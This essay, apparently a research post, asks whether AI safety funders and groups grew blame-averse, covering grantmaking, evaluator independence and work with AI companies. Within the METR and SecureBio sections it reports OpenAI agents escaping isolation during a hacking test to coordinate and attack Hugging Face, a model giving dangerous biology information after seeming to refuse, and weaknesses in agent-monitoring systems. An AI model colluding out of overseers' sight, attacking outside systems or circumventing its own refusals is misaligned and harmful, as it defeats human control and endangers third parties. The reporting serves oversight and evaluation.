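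Tailwind should lead to more new organisations, but they won't necessarily be built around unusual ideas. A funder can decide, for example, that the field needs accident investigators for AI, and then recruit someone to start that organisation. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that this works well for ideas a funder already knows about, while open applications turn up projects nobody thought to ask for. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for AI proposals by spring 2026 so that staff could spend more time designing organisations and finding founders. That may have been a sensible use of their time, but it also made it harder for people they didn't know to bring them unexpected ideas.

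In his March letter, Berger warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors".

### Small and unusual grants

Some of the field's most successful organisations began with small, speculative grants. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a side project run by people affiliated with a student initiative at Stanford. The project became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and it reported that over 80% of its alumni worked full-time in AI safety and security.

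The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in grants of this kind. It made more than 820 of them between 2017 and 2026, totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $43,000. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* described its role as supporting independent researchers, people changing careers, and promising projects that other funders might find "weirder". In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing the fund.

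In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, who ran the fund, gave several reasons for the closure. He wrote that there had been few other AI safety funders when the fund started, but that several now made many grants. He thought full-time grantmaking left too little time for the research and organisation-building that improve a grantmaker's judgement. He and his colleagues also had other work that seemed more valuable.

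But Parikh also described pressure from the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Many of the grants that excited him most were legally complicated, because they went to individuals, businesses or projects close to policy advocacy. Others created reputational risks for CEA and effective altruism. Over time, he found himself adjusting which grants he would consider to fit CEA's "operational realities".

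This is direct evidence that a grantmaker changed his choices because of the trouble some grants might cause, but weaker evidence of a fear of being judged by results. Parikh emphasized legal risk and the time such grants took more than bad publicity. He called CEA's position reasonable, though he didn't want to make grants under those conditions. CEA runs other projects that a legal mistake or a scandal could hurt, so its caution may have been prudent.

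His kind of grant still exists. CEA's grantmaking arm is replacing the fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and about $1 million to start with. It expects most grants to be under $150,000 and most to achieve little, with a few successes making up for the rest. A small minority of its grants may go to work on digital minds. Parikh says the legally awkward grants are still within its scope, and that CEA is trying to make them easier.

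Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking platform started by Habryka. It planned to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, several times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in 2024. Dustin Moskovitz is one of the donors. In 2024 he said he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, but two years later he was giving money through a platform run by one of its best-known members, who was also one of his most persistent critics. His share isn't public, but his participation is hard to reconcile with a complete and lasting blacklist.

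*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* described several other small funders that appeared in the year after FTX collapsed. Four of them together committed $8.5 million to $9.7 million, but it was unclear how much of that was new money. One was Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka later stopped developing. Another, Manifund, made 234 grants worth about $6 million in 2025. So individuals and new projects lost one well-known fund but still had several places to apply. They also received a very small share of the field's money. Coefficient Giving committed about ten times as much in August 2026 as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in its whole existence.

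### Conventional and speculative work

Open Philanthropy's technical grants in 2024 leaned toward work with visible results. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that the technical team spent about $25 million of its $46 million for the year on better benchmarks, or standard tests, for the abilities of AI agents. Benchmarks are easy to explain, and governments and AI companies were already using some of those the team funded.

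One critic went through the grants database and complained that very few of the technical grants were directly aimed at making AI systems safe. Someone at Open Philanthropy answered that tests showing what AI can do, and how quickly it is improving, can persuade people to invest in safeguards. If the staff believed this when they made the grants, they weren't choosing them to avoid blame, even though the grants were easy to defend.

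AI policy work may have had a similar bias, since lobbying can make enemies and research papers rarely embarrass a donor. A former leader of an AI advocacy group estimated that there were three researchers for every advocate working on US AI policy, but attributed this to most grantmakers having backgrounds in research and feeling more comfortable funding it. They might have made the same choices even if FTX had never existed.

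The grants database is an incomplete source for measuring these things. Berger warned in 2025 that it gave an increasingly inaccurate picture, because it generally leaves out grants that other donors make on his organisation's advice. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* said that the database might be missing as much as half of the organisation's 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

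The missing grants may not be typical. If sensitive projects are more likely to stay private, or to go to a donor other than Good Ventures, the database will make Coefficient Giving look more conventional than it is. The database could also hide a retreat by Good Ventures if other donors took over the unusual work. The digital minds researchers who lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 could later apply elsewhere, for example to a Longview fund for that topic.

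### Which explanations fit the dates

Several things besides fear of blame could have changed what funders did. They should have affected different years and different kinds of grant.

| Possible cause | 2022 pause | 2024 withdrawal | Growth in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less money after share prices fell and FTX collapsed | Fits well | Fits badly | Does not fit |
| Too few grantmakers | Fits partly | Fits partly | Limited the growth |
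| Shorter AI timelines | Does not fit | Fits partly | Fits well |
| Expected new donors | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits well |
| Fear of blame | Possible, with little sign of it | Possible | Fits badly |

GiveWell's charities share a main donor with AI safety but carry little risk of scandal, which makes them a useful comparison. Both had to adjust to having less money in 2022, and both grew quickly in 2026. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expected more money from Good Ventures and others. When funding for both rises or falls together, the most likely cause is one that affects the whole budget.

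The 2024 withdrawal was different because a lack of money can't explain it. Good Ventures dropped a few small areas that its own advisers still wanted to explore, while planning to give more overall. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen sharply in 2022, but by June 2024 they were worth more than before the fall. Karnofsky had also said in 2022 that Meta shares were a smaller part of the wealth of the couple who fund Good Ventures than some people assumed.

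Hiring more staff would not have fully solved the problem. Good Ventures said its leaders' attention was limited, and more grant officers might have saved Moskovitz some time if he had trusted their judgement, but they wouldn't have given him more conviction about insects.

The shortage of grantmakers does explain the slow growth of technical AI safety funding before 2025. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff had held this work back for a year or two and that the organisation had struggled to hire people with the right skills. His team looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Coefficient Giving later admitted it had been slow to see how much AI progress was raising the value of technical safety research.

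Technical research is one of the easiest parts of AI safety to defend. If fear of blame had shaped Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 and 2024, technical research should have been one of the first areas to benefit. Its funding stayed small, which counts against a general retreat into defensible choices.

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left that money unspent for another year. It extended a job application deadline because too few people applied. It also competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year.

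One reader doubted that staffing was the limit, naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million and asking why Coefficient Giving didn't give it to them. A staff member replied that some groups wanted to depend less on its money, and that others could put more money to use but not usefully enough to meet its funding bar. Others had only recently found a use for more money or were waiting for someone to review them. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving already funded almost all of the five. These answers make the staff shortage more believable, although the funding bar has nothing to do with staffing.

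It is hard to tell from the grants alone whether funders were short of grantmakers or afraid of blame. Either would lead them to favour renewals, famous names and large institutions, which take less time to check and are easier to defend. Hiring more grantmakers should lead to more small and unusual grants if time was the obstacle, but only to more grants of the same kinds if the obstacle was fear.

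Coefficient Giving has also sped up its approvals. A typical AI or biosecurity grant now needs only one person's active approval besides the main investigator's. This gives more power to the officers who know most about a project, which should help unusual proposals that are hard to explain to a committee. However, Coefficient Giving removed steps especially for grants that were clearly good enough, and an unusual project may not seem clearly good enough at first.

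In explaining its AI expansion, Coefficient Giving puts the most stress on shorter AI timelines, meaning that it now expects powerful AI sooner. Berger wrote that he had started each recent year half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who predicted fast progress had been much more accurate than he had. Emily Oehlsen, who leads the AI safety and biosecurity work, said her timelines had shortened because of better AI systems, the spread of AI agents that write software, and AI companies' rapid revenue growth. A funder that expects powerful AI within a few years will spend faster for reasons unrelated to blame, and may also lose interest in projects that would take 20 years to produce results.

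Coefficient Giving has another reason to hurry, which is that new donors may be coming. Smith cites an estimate that planned stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Donating 10% of that each year would come to around $40 billion. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving wants them to start growing before the money arrives.

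New donors could make grantmaking either braver or more timid. If one donor finds an applicant embarrassing, the applicant can try another, but an adviser with more clients has more people to upset. Berger said in his March letter that growth and work with other donors would bring a natural temptation toward caution, some of it appropriate, but that he wanted to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets". He told Smith that being weird was a drawback, but that philanthropy was well placed to support causes that had a strong ethical argument but lacked majority support. Grants from 2027 onward will be a better test than these statements of intent.

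The timing of the 2024 withdrawal, seven months after the OpenAI board crisis, is reasonably consistent with fear of blame. Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the next two years, when Coefficient Giving greatly expanded its AI work while political attacks on the field's donors intensified. Fear could still have affected particular grants, but it can't have been the main influence on how much money the field received.

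### Records that could answer the question

Coefficient Giving's staff could learn much more from records that outsiders can't see. The most useful would be rankings made before anyone asked what the donor, Good Ventures, would accept. Its limits did serious harm if it declined many grants that the staff had ranked near the top, but not if it mostly declined grants near the cut-off. The staff have shown that they can rank an entire portfolio, as they did in the winter of 2022, though Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy".

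Readers asked Open Philanthropy to publish that ranking. Several organisations, including Lightcone, said they would be happy for others to see how their own grants ranked. Other readers warned that people would treat a low tier as a judgment of the whole organisation, when it only described one grant. With about 142 grants, asking every grantee for permission could also have taken a lot of senior staff time. An independent researcher could avoid most of these problems by studying the rankings in private and publishing only the overall results.

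Rejected applications would help distinguish fear of blame from a higher funding bar. Suppose staff had scored every proposal for expected impact and, separately, for how odd it would look to an outsider. A higher bar after 2022 should have made odd and ordinary proposals with the same impact score harder to fund by about the same amount. If only the odd ones became harder to fund, a higher bar alone would not explain the change. Fear of a bad headline could, but so could a donor's moral objection or the time a proposal took to check, and the reasons recorded at the time would help tell these apart.

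A researcher could also follow projects that Coefficient Giving rejected but that found funding elsewhere. If the unconventional ones did better than the ordinary projects it had barely accepted, Coefficient Giving was probably holding unconventional projects to too high a standard. The comparison would require many projects and several years, because a few great successes could account for most of the value.

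Both the rankings and the rejections would miss ideas that people never proposed. Staff might also score a project lower because they already knew the donor disliked it, as Habryka suspected. To find those cases, someone would have to ask applicants and grant officers, in confidence, what they had decided not to suggest.

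## Whether AI safety groups avoid AI companies

In 2026, AI safety groups were testing frontier AI companies' models, working in their offices, joining their staff and taking large grants connected to them. This is evidence against one version of the complaint about fear of blame, which is that the OpenAI episodes taught safety groups to keep their distance from these companies. The episodes could have had that effect, because the 2017 grant tied a funder's name to OpenAI, and after the board crisis critics blamed a whole movement for the decision of a few directors.

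### What changed after 2023

Lab engagement can mean funding an AI company, taking its money, working for it, evaluating its models, or advising or governing it.

| Kind of engagement | Before November 2023 | In 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding a company | Rare but important, as with the 2017 grant and early investments in Anthropic | Companies have little need of donors' money |
| Taking its money | Modest, including a joint industry and donor fund of just over $10 million | Single grants of $7.5 million and $17.2 million, and payment for some evaluations |
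| Working there | Common, and 80,000 Hours advertised the jobs | Still common, including for former senior staff of the main funder |
| Evaluating its models | A few tests before release | Regular tests and reviews, and some investigations on company premises |
| Advising or governing it | People with ties to Open Philanthropy sat on OpenAI's board | A former adviser to Open Philanthropy sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board |

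Fear is a poor explanation for the change in the first row. OpenAI has grown so much since 2017 that another $30 million would buy very little influence there. Donors would have had little reason to repeat the grant even if everyone had been happy with it.

AI companies now give money to the safety field. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI doesn't influence which projects the fund selects, so researchers can benefit from its money without dealing with the company.

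Safety-minded people have not entirely withdrawn from governing OpenAI, although the board crisis was a disaster for those governing it and the event most likely to drive them away. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the 2017 grant, has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company. He also sits on the foundation's safety committee, which oversees safety practices at the company too, and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

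One appointment isn't enough to show how the whole field feels about such roles, and the companies also choose whom to invite. If fewer people from EA organisations sit on their boards than in 2023, that may be because the companies want to avoid a repeat of the crisis. The growth in evaluations is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because it depends on whether companies will admit outsiders as well as whether outsiders will take part.

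### SecureBio's grant from the OpenAI Foundation

SecureBio is a non-profit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics. Its Detection division sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, which lets it look for pathogens that are not on any list of known threats. Its AI division tests whether AI models, including OpenAI's, could help someone cause biological harm.

In August 2026, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation for Detection. The money is meant to shorten the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, and to extend the nasal swab programme to three more cities. By comparison, in November 2024 Open Philanthropy had recommended $4 million for SecureBio over three years.

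The head of Detection explained publicly how the grant came about. In May 2025 he met someone at OpenAI who was thinking about how to prepare for models that could seriously help attackers create pandemics. When he told his team, their main response was that OpenAI might start by not making such models. He thought this was largely fair, but other companies were pushing ahead too, so he believed the world would need better defences even if OpenAI stopped. His contact later moved to the Foundation, where the discussions continued.

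From the beginning, one of his two worries was that the money might make SecureBio less willing to criticise OpenAI. The Foundation is formally separate from OpenAI, but its endowment is a stake of about a quarter in the company, and the two boards are almost identical. The AI division might soften its criticism of OpenAI in the hope that Detection would get another grant.

SecureBio tried to prevent this by separating the two divisions. They have different leaders, budgets and tasks, and Detection keeps the grant in its own account. The grant's terms forbid spending it on model evaluations and place no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. Nobody in Detection reviews the AI division's reports before publication. The head of Detection also promised to speak publicly, and if necessary resign, if anyone used the funding to pressure the evaluators.

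An early test of the arrangement came in April 2026, when the AI division evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. The division's leaders knew that Detection had been discussing the grant for months and still had no answer. SecureBio published the evaluation anyway. It reported that the model beat every human expert's score on the evaluators' tests of biological knowledge, and that it sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous request and then gave useful information. The evaluators considered the model's refusals fairly robust overall, but they had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around them.

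The evaluators published unwelcome findings when a donor could most easily have taken offence, which is good evidence against the crudest version of the worry. It is weaker evidence against what the head of Detection saw as the real threat to independence, a subtle drift towards generosity that nobody asks for, and a single report can't rule that out. OpenAI had also paid SecureBio's costs for the evaluation, which is a more direct financial tie than a grant to a different division.

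His other worry was that the grant would make OpenAI less careful. The company might feel freer to take risks if it knew someone was watching for outbreaks, or it might use the grant as political cover when critics demanded more expensive precautions. The political cover was his largest concern, but he expected the benefit of earlier warnings to be much greater. He argued that if making the world safer were bad because it let companies relax, then making the world visibly more dangerous would be good, which seemed to him a terrible idea.

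A critic on LessWrong answered that OpenAI was already reckless and that SecureBio was helping to legitimise its behaviour. The critic thought the whole AI race had come from people who each calculated that their own contribution would do little harm. This is a serious objection to the head of Detection's reasoning, because a choice that looks harmless on its own can still be part of a damaging pattern. The head of Detection replied by asking how turning down the money would make OpenAI more careful if the critic expected it to push ahead regardless.

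He estimated that refusing the OpenAI-affiliated money would have delayed the start of the work by about six months. If SecureBio had also refused money from Anthropic's employees and from Coefficient Giving, he thought Detection would probably have had to shrink drastically or do less valuable work to please other funders. SecureBio took a grant that was easy to criticize because it thought the work was worth the criticism, which is the opposite of a defensive decision.

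### METR inside the companies

METR is a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, where its team tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023. METR's *Updates* shows that it now works much more closely with both companies. In 2026 it tested their new models before release, published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and sent staff to spend three weeks probing each company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents.

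METR's longest assessment was at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The team saw internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

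Anthropic could also remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the team was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR about much of the evidence for its conclusions.

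The access has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

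Anthropic gave METR more access between those two reviews. In October it began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic had its own reasons to do this, because it had signed an accord with the White House in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Still, METR's critical review in May did not end the relationship.

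METR's other major investigation in 2026 concerned OpenAI. In July some of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during a hacking test, communicated on an unsanctioned message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) described what they learned from six days at OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to give them more complete records. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 detailed transcripts.

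OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, and its plans for fixing the problem. It could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning the investigators could print. The investigators said that, apart from the redactions they pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR spent much longer at Anthropic and studied a broader subject there, but it could publish less of its best evidence than at OpenAI, where it could publish most of what mattered.

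One commenter thought OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for allowing an independent investigation. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and thought the law might have to force companies to do so.

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies. They knew a damaging report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders to study the next serious incident, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their main claims. This is the clearest admission by any of these groups that fear of consequences changed their work. But they feared losing companies' cooperation, and that fear makes an evaluator treat a company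 more gently rather than avoid it.

### Who pays for an evaluation

Evaluators disagree about whether to take companies' money. METR refuses it, and also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it studies. The OpenAI investigation alone used about $400,000 worth. METR discloses this, and the credits are used for experiments on the company's own models, but they are still a benefit the company could withdraw.

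Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, takes the opposite view on payment. It generally asks companies to pay a fair market price, and says it wants evaluation to develop like larger, well-established industries. Under Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), payment can't depend on the results, and employees with a financial interest in a company don't work on its evaluation. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. That rule would bar a grant like SecureBio's if it came directly from OpenAI, but the published wording doesn't make clear whether it also covers grants from a separate foundation.

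SecureBio charges for some evaluations, does others for free, and discloses which ones it was paid for. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but gives them no authority to hide a bad result.

These rules restrict what evaluators accept but let them keep working with the companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI and sold all her shares in it to reduce any "real or perceived" conflict with METR's work. The sale protected METR's mission as well as her reputation, because people outside the companies can't check most of what METR sees. If they stop trusting METR, its assessments lose much of their value, even when they are correct.

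METR can afford to be strict because other donors support it. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months in 2026, and Barnes has explained that it has to compete with AI companies for staff. A small evaluator without such donors might have to choose between charging the companies and closing. METR's rule could also cost it more if many of the new donors Coefficient Giving expects are employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

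Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described. The head of SecureBio's Detection division considered access by far the most worrying incentive for evaluators, because companies decide who can test their models and on what terms. He had the impression that companies often give evaluators little time for testing, or only let them see a model with its safeguards on. He thought the best remedy was for governments to require evaluations, so that a company couldn't punish a critical evaluator by choosing a friendlier one.

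### The dispute over OpenAI jobs

In 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours told readers that leading AI companies were good places to build skills, credentials and connections. Its job board listed non-safety jobs at these companies, and critics had begun to object before the board crisis. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen sent its staff a list of jobs that seemed to help the companies grow commercially, and they removed one of them.

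Ellen made the argument publicly in early 2024, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. He wrote this about three months after OpenAI's board crisis, so the crisis had not frightened 80,000 Hours away from OpenAI.

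OpenAI's later behaviour did more to change its position. In the spring of 2024 several safety researchers left the company, and some said they had lost confidence in it. The public also learned that departing employees had signed agreements not to criticise it. Barnes had signed one. That summer a LessWrong writer called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the job board altogether. The writer thought OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that it should have to prove it was worth joining before getting free help with recruitment. The writer accepted that individuals with a clear plan might still do good there, but said a job board reaches many people who know little about the company.

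The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first. The previous month, the job board had cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety roles, a small share of the jobs the company advertised. He said a listing was not an endorsement, and that these jobs could still be good opportunities to work on an important problem.

Several readers were unconvinced. One, who recruits people into AI safety, said people who trusted 80,000 Hours would read a listing as a recommendation, whatever the staff intended. This reader wanted at least a warning beside each listing and was considering a boycott. Another asked whether 80,000 Hours would advertise a job as an environmental manager at British Petroleum, since cleaning up an oil company's accidents also helps it keep selling oil.

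80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI listings its staff thought useful and put up with the criticism. If it had been acting mainly to avoid blame, it would probably have removed every OpenAI job. That would have ended the complaints, and OpenAI could have advertised elsewhere. Its critics weren't mainly asking it to protect its image either. The reader who threatened a boycott said the problem was "not an optics concern", because people might make bad career decisions.

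### From the main funder to Anthropic

Some of the people best placed to learn from the OpenAI grant have joined AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, joined Anthropic in January 2025, though his choice is weaker evidence about the field because he is married to Anthropic's president. Later that year, Joe Carlsmith, who had written about AI risk and related questions for about seven years, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help shape the character of its AI model. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, moved to METR rather than an AI company and was one of the three people who investigated OpenAI.

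When Carlsmith explained his decision, a commenter asked why he was comfortable accepting shares in the company. The commenter thought someone who helps judge whether an AI model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if it's found unsafe. Someone replied that many strong researchers care about both safety and money, and that if companies paid safety staff much less than their colleagues, some of these researchers would work on making AI more powerful instead.

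These moves obviously invited criticism from people who already accused the field's donors of being too close to Anthropic. Anyone who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassing their former employer would probably not have moved. But higher pay can outweigh the fear of embarrassment, so some of those who moved may still have felt it.

### The arguments for staying away and for going in

Ellen argues against working at AI companies because of the work's effects, not how it looks. Ellen thinks a safety team helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers, which critics call safety-washing. Techniques for understanding or controlling a model can also make it easier to sell. An employee who works long hours among highly paid colleagues may gradually lose the ability to judge what the company is doing.

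A commenter replied that the company would fill the job anyway, with someone less skilled and less worried about safety. The safety-washing would continue, and the company would have one fewer employee arguing for caution. The commenter even defended taking jobs that make AI more capable, because managers might find a worried engineer harder to dismiss than a safety researcher, who is expected to worry.

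This reply is more convincing for one applicant than for a large career organisation. A company can replace one person who turns down a job, but it may have trouble finding good candidates if every organisation that advises safety-minded people stops recommending it. Ellen wanted this kind of collective refusal, partly to show the public that the field did not endorse the race to build AI. But it would also deprive the company of many of the insiders who the commenter hoped would change its culture. OpenAI's record gives Ellen some support, since two groups of safety-minded staff had left by mid-2024, though nobody knows how the company would have behaved if they had never worked there.

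The claim that access softens criticism has mixed support. METR criticised Anthropic's risk reports while working closely with the company, and SecureBio published unwelcome findings about GPT-5.5. But the investigators at OpenAI admitted that the relationship affected how they wrote. Evaluators can reduce this problem by disclosing the terms of the relationship, as METR did, but readers still can't know what a more independent investigator would have written.

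People who favour engagement emphasise that an outsider can't learn much about a company's most advanced systems without its help. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace came largely from data the company had never published. If METR had refused Anthropic's terms, the public would have had neither that data nor METR's conclusion. The obvious objection is that the company still decides how much of the evidence the public sees. The arrangement becomes harmful if politicians treat it as a substitute for inspections that companies can't control.

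Engagement can also improve a company's safeguards. METR's staff found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the companies a chance to fix them. Someone who thinks the companies shouldn't be building AI systems like theirs at all can answer, as the reader who mentioned British Petroleum did, that making a harmful business safer also makes it more profitable and easier to defend. This objection is strongest if the company would have to slow down without the help, and much weaker if it would carry on with worse safeguards. Most people in these disputes expected OpenAI to carry on, including several who wanted nothing to do with the company.

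### Looking for fear of blame

A group may avoid working with an AI company for several reasons. It may have a conflict-of-interest rule, such as METR's refusal of payment, to protect the credibility of its work. It may judge, as Ellen did, that engagement does harm, and will then usually want everyone else to stay away too. Or it may fear later blame, and refuse work it thinks would help the mission because it doesn't want to answer for the result. A group with this last motive wouldn't object if somebody else did the work.

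There is very little direct evidence that groups turn down useful work with AI companies because they expect to be blamed for it. No one in the disputes over SecureBio, METR and 80,000 Hours described doing so. The nearest thing is Luke Muehlhauser's remark that some groups might want to avoid Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies. That would mean avoiding a funder linked to the companies rather than the companies themselves, and a policy group could have good reasons to do so, such as keeping the trust of the legislators it advises. SecureBio's critic on LessWrong warned that a journalist could easily portray the organisation as being in bed with OpenAI, but SecureBio had taken the grant despite that risk.

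Some groups may avoid AI companies out of fear, despite the lack of evidence. An organisation that declined an invitation would have little reason to announce it, and could honestly cite a conflict-of-interest rule, even one stricter than necessary. Groups that work with companies are much easier to find because they publish reports. Some small organisations may have stayed away after seeing how people treated Open Philanthropy, but only confidential interviews or companies' records of who turned them down could show how many.

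Fear of blame could also affect groups that do work with companies. The head of SecureBio's Detection division asked readers to tell him if they saw the organisation being unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic, or "unfairly negative in overcorrecting". An evaluator who is afraid of seeming too close to a company might write a harsher report than the evidence supports. This would also be a defensive decision, and it would be hard to detect because most readers would see the harshness as a sign of independence.

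## What the three episodes teach once the results are set aside

People who think AI safety funders became too timid and people who think they used to be careless both claim to have learned from the three episodes. A bad result can make almost any lesson sound convincing. After OpenAI became a commercial giant, an observer could conclude that donors should never fund AI companies, that Open Philanthropy should have demanded stricter terms, or that it should have spent more and got a second board seat.

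A real lesson rests on something the people involved could have known or done at the time, would still be good advice if the outcome had been different, and identifies a practice that somebody can change. "Ask who audits a donor's company before building a budget around his fortune" meets all three conditions. A charity could have asked in early 2022, the question would have been sensible even if FTX had been sound, and asking it is a specific practice, unlike "Be more careful about donors."

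People can also learn facts from a result without learning that anyone decided badly. Since November 2023, everyone has known that many of OpenAI's staff were prepared to follow Altman out of the company. A future board would be foolish to ignore that, but that doesn't mean the directors should have known it beforehand.

### How far one bad result should move a judgement

Outsiders who can't see how someone made a decision would be wrong to ignore its results altogether. Unlike the students in Baron and Hershey's experiments, grantees and journalists usually know much less than the person who decided, so a scandal gives them some evidence of how carefully a funder works.

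In a hypothetical group of 1,000 funders, 700 check their donors and grantees carefully and 300 don't. Each year, a careful funder has a 5% chance of a scandal and a careless one has a 15% chance, so on average 35 careful funders and 45 careless ones will have a scandal. An outsider who knew nothing else about a funder would initially be 70% confident that it was careful. After a scandal, that confidence should fall to 44%, because 35 of the 80 funders with scandals are careful. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

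| What the outsider learns | Confidence that the funder is careful |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 70% |
| It had a year without a scandal | 72% |
| One of its long shots achieved nothing | 69% |
| It had a scandal | 44% |
| It keeps good records | 91% |
| It keeps good records and had a scandal | 78% |

A scandal should count for much more than a quiet year, because even careless funders usually avoid scandal. So people who remember failures better than successes aren't always being unfair. But an outsider who was 70% confident that the funder was careful has overreacted if a scandal leaves them 90% confident that it is careless.

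Ordinary failures should count for very little. The third row is based on the assumption that 90% of a careful funder's long shots achieve nothing, compared with 95% of a careless funder's. Because careful funders fail almost as often as careless ones, one more failure is hardly evidence of carelessness.

The last two rows assume that 90% of careful funders and 20% of careless ones could produce good records. An outsider who has seen the records needs to rely less on the scandal, and one who knew for certain how the funder worked wouldn't need it at all. So a funder that stops explaining itself to avoid criticism, as Moskovitz said he would, gives reasonable people more cause to judge it by its results.

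Applying the same drop for each episode, which would take the outsider from 70% to 8%, makes sense only if the same people were responsible for all three failures. But a grantmaker, a fraudulent businessman and a company's directors made these decisions, so the last two episodes are weak evidence about how carefully Open Philanthropy chose its grants. The 5% and 15% also have to be honest estimates of the risk beforehand. Someone who decides after a scandal that a careful funder could not have had one will conclude that every funder with a scandal was careless.

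### A board seat without enforceable terms

Open Philanthropy made the OpenAI grant mainly for the partnership, so the grant's value depended on what Open Philanthropy could do as a partner. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), careful analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy would review the partnership informally each year and more thoroughly after three years, asking whether it had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

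The published reasoning included no promise by OpenAI to do these things, and no condition under which Open Philanthropy could withhold the second or third $10 million. Karnofsky could vote, ask questions and try to persuade people, but he could not make OpenAI do anything the rest of the board opposed.

It is hard to tell how much he achieved. The well-informed commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that he was "holding space" for concerns about safety and governance and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that one director's influence is generally hard to establish because nobody knows what the board would have done without that person.

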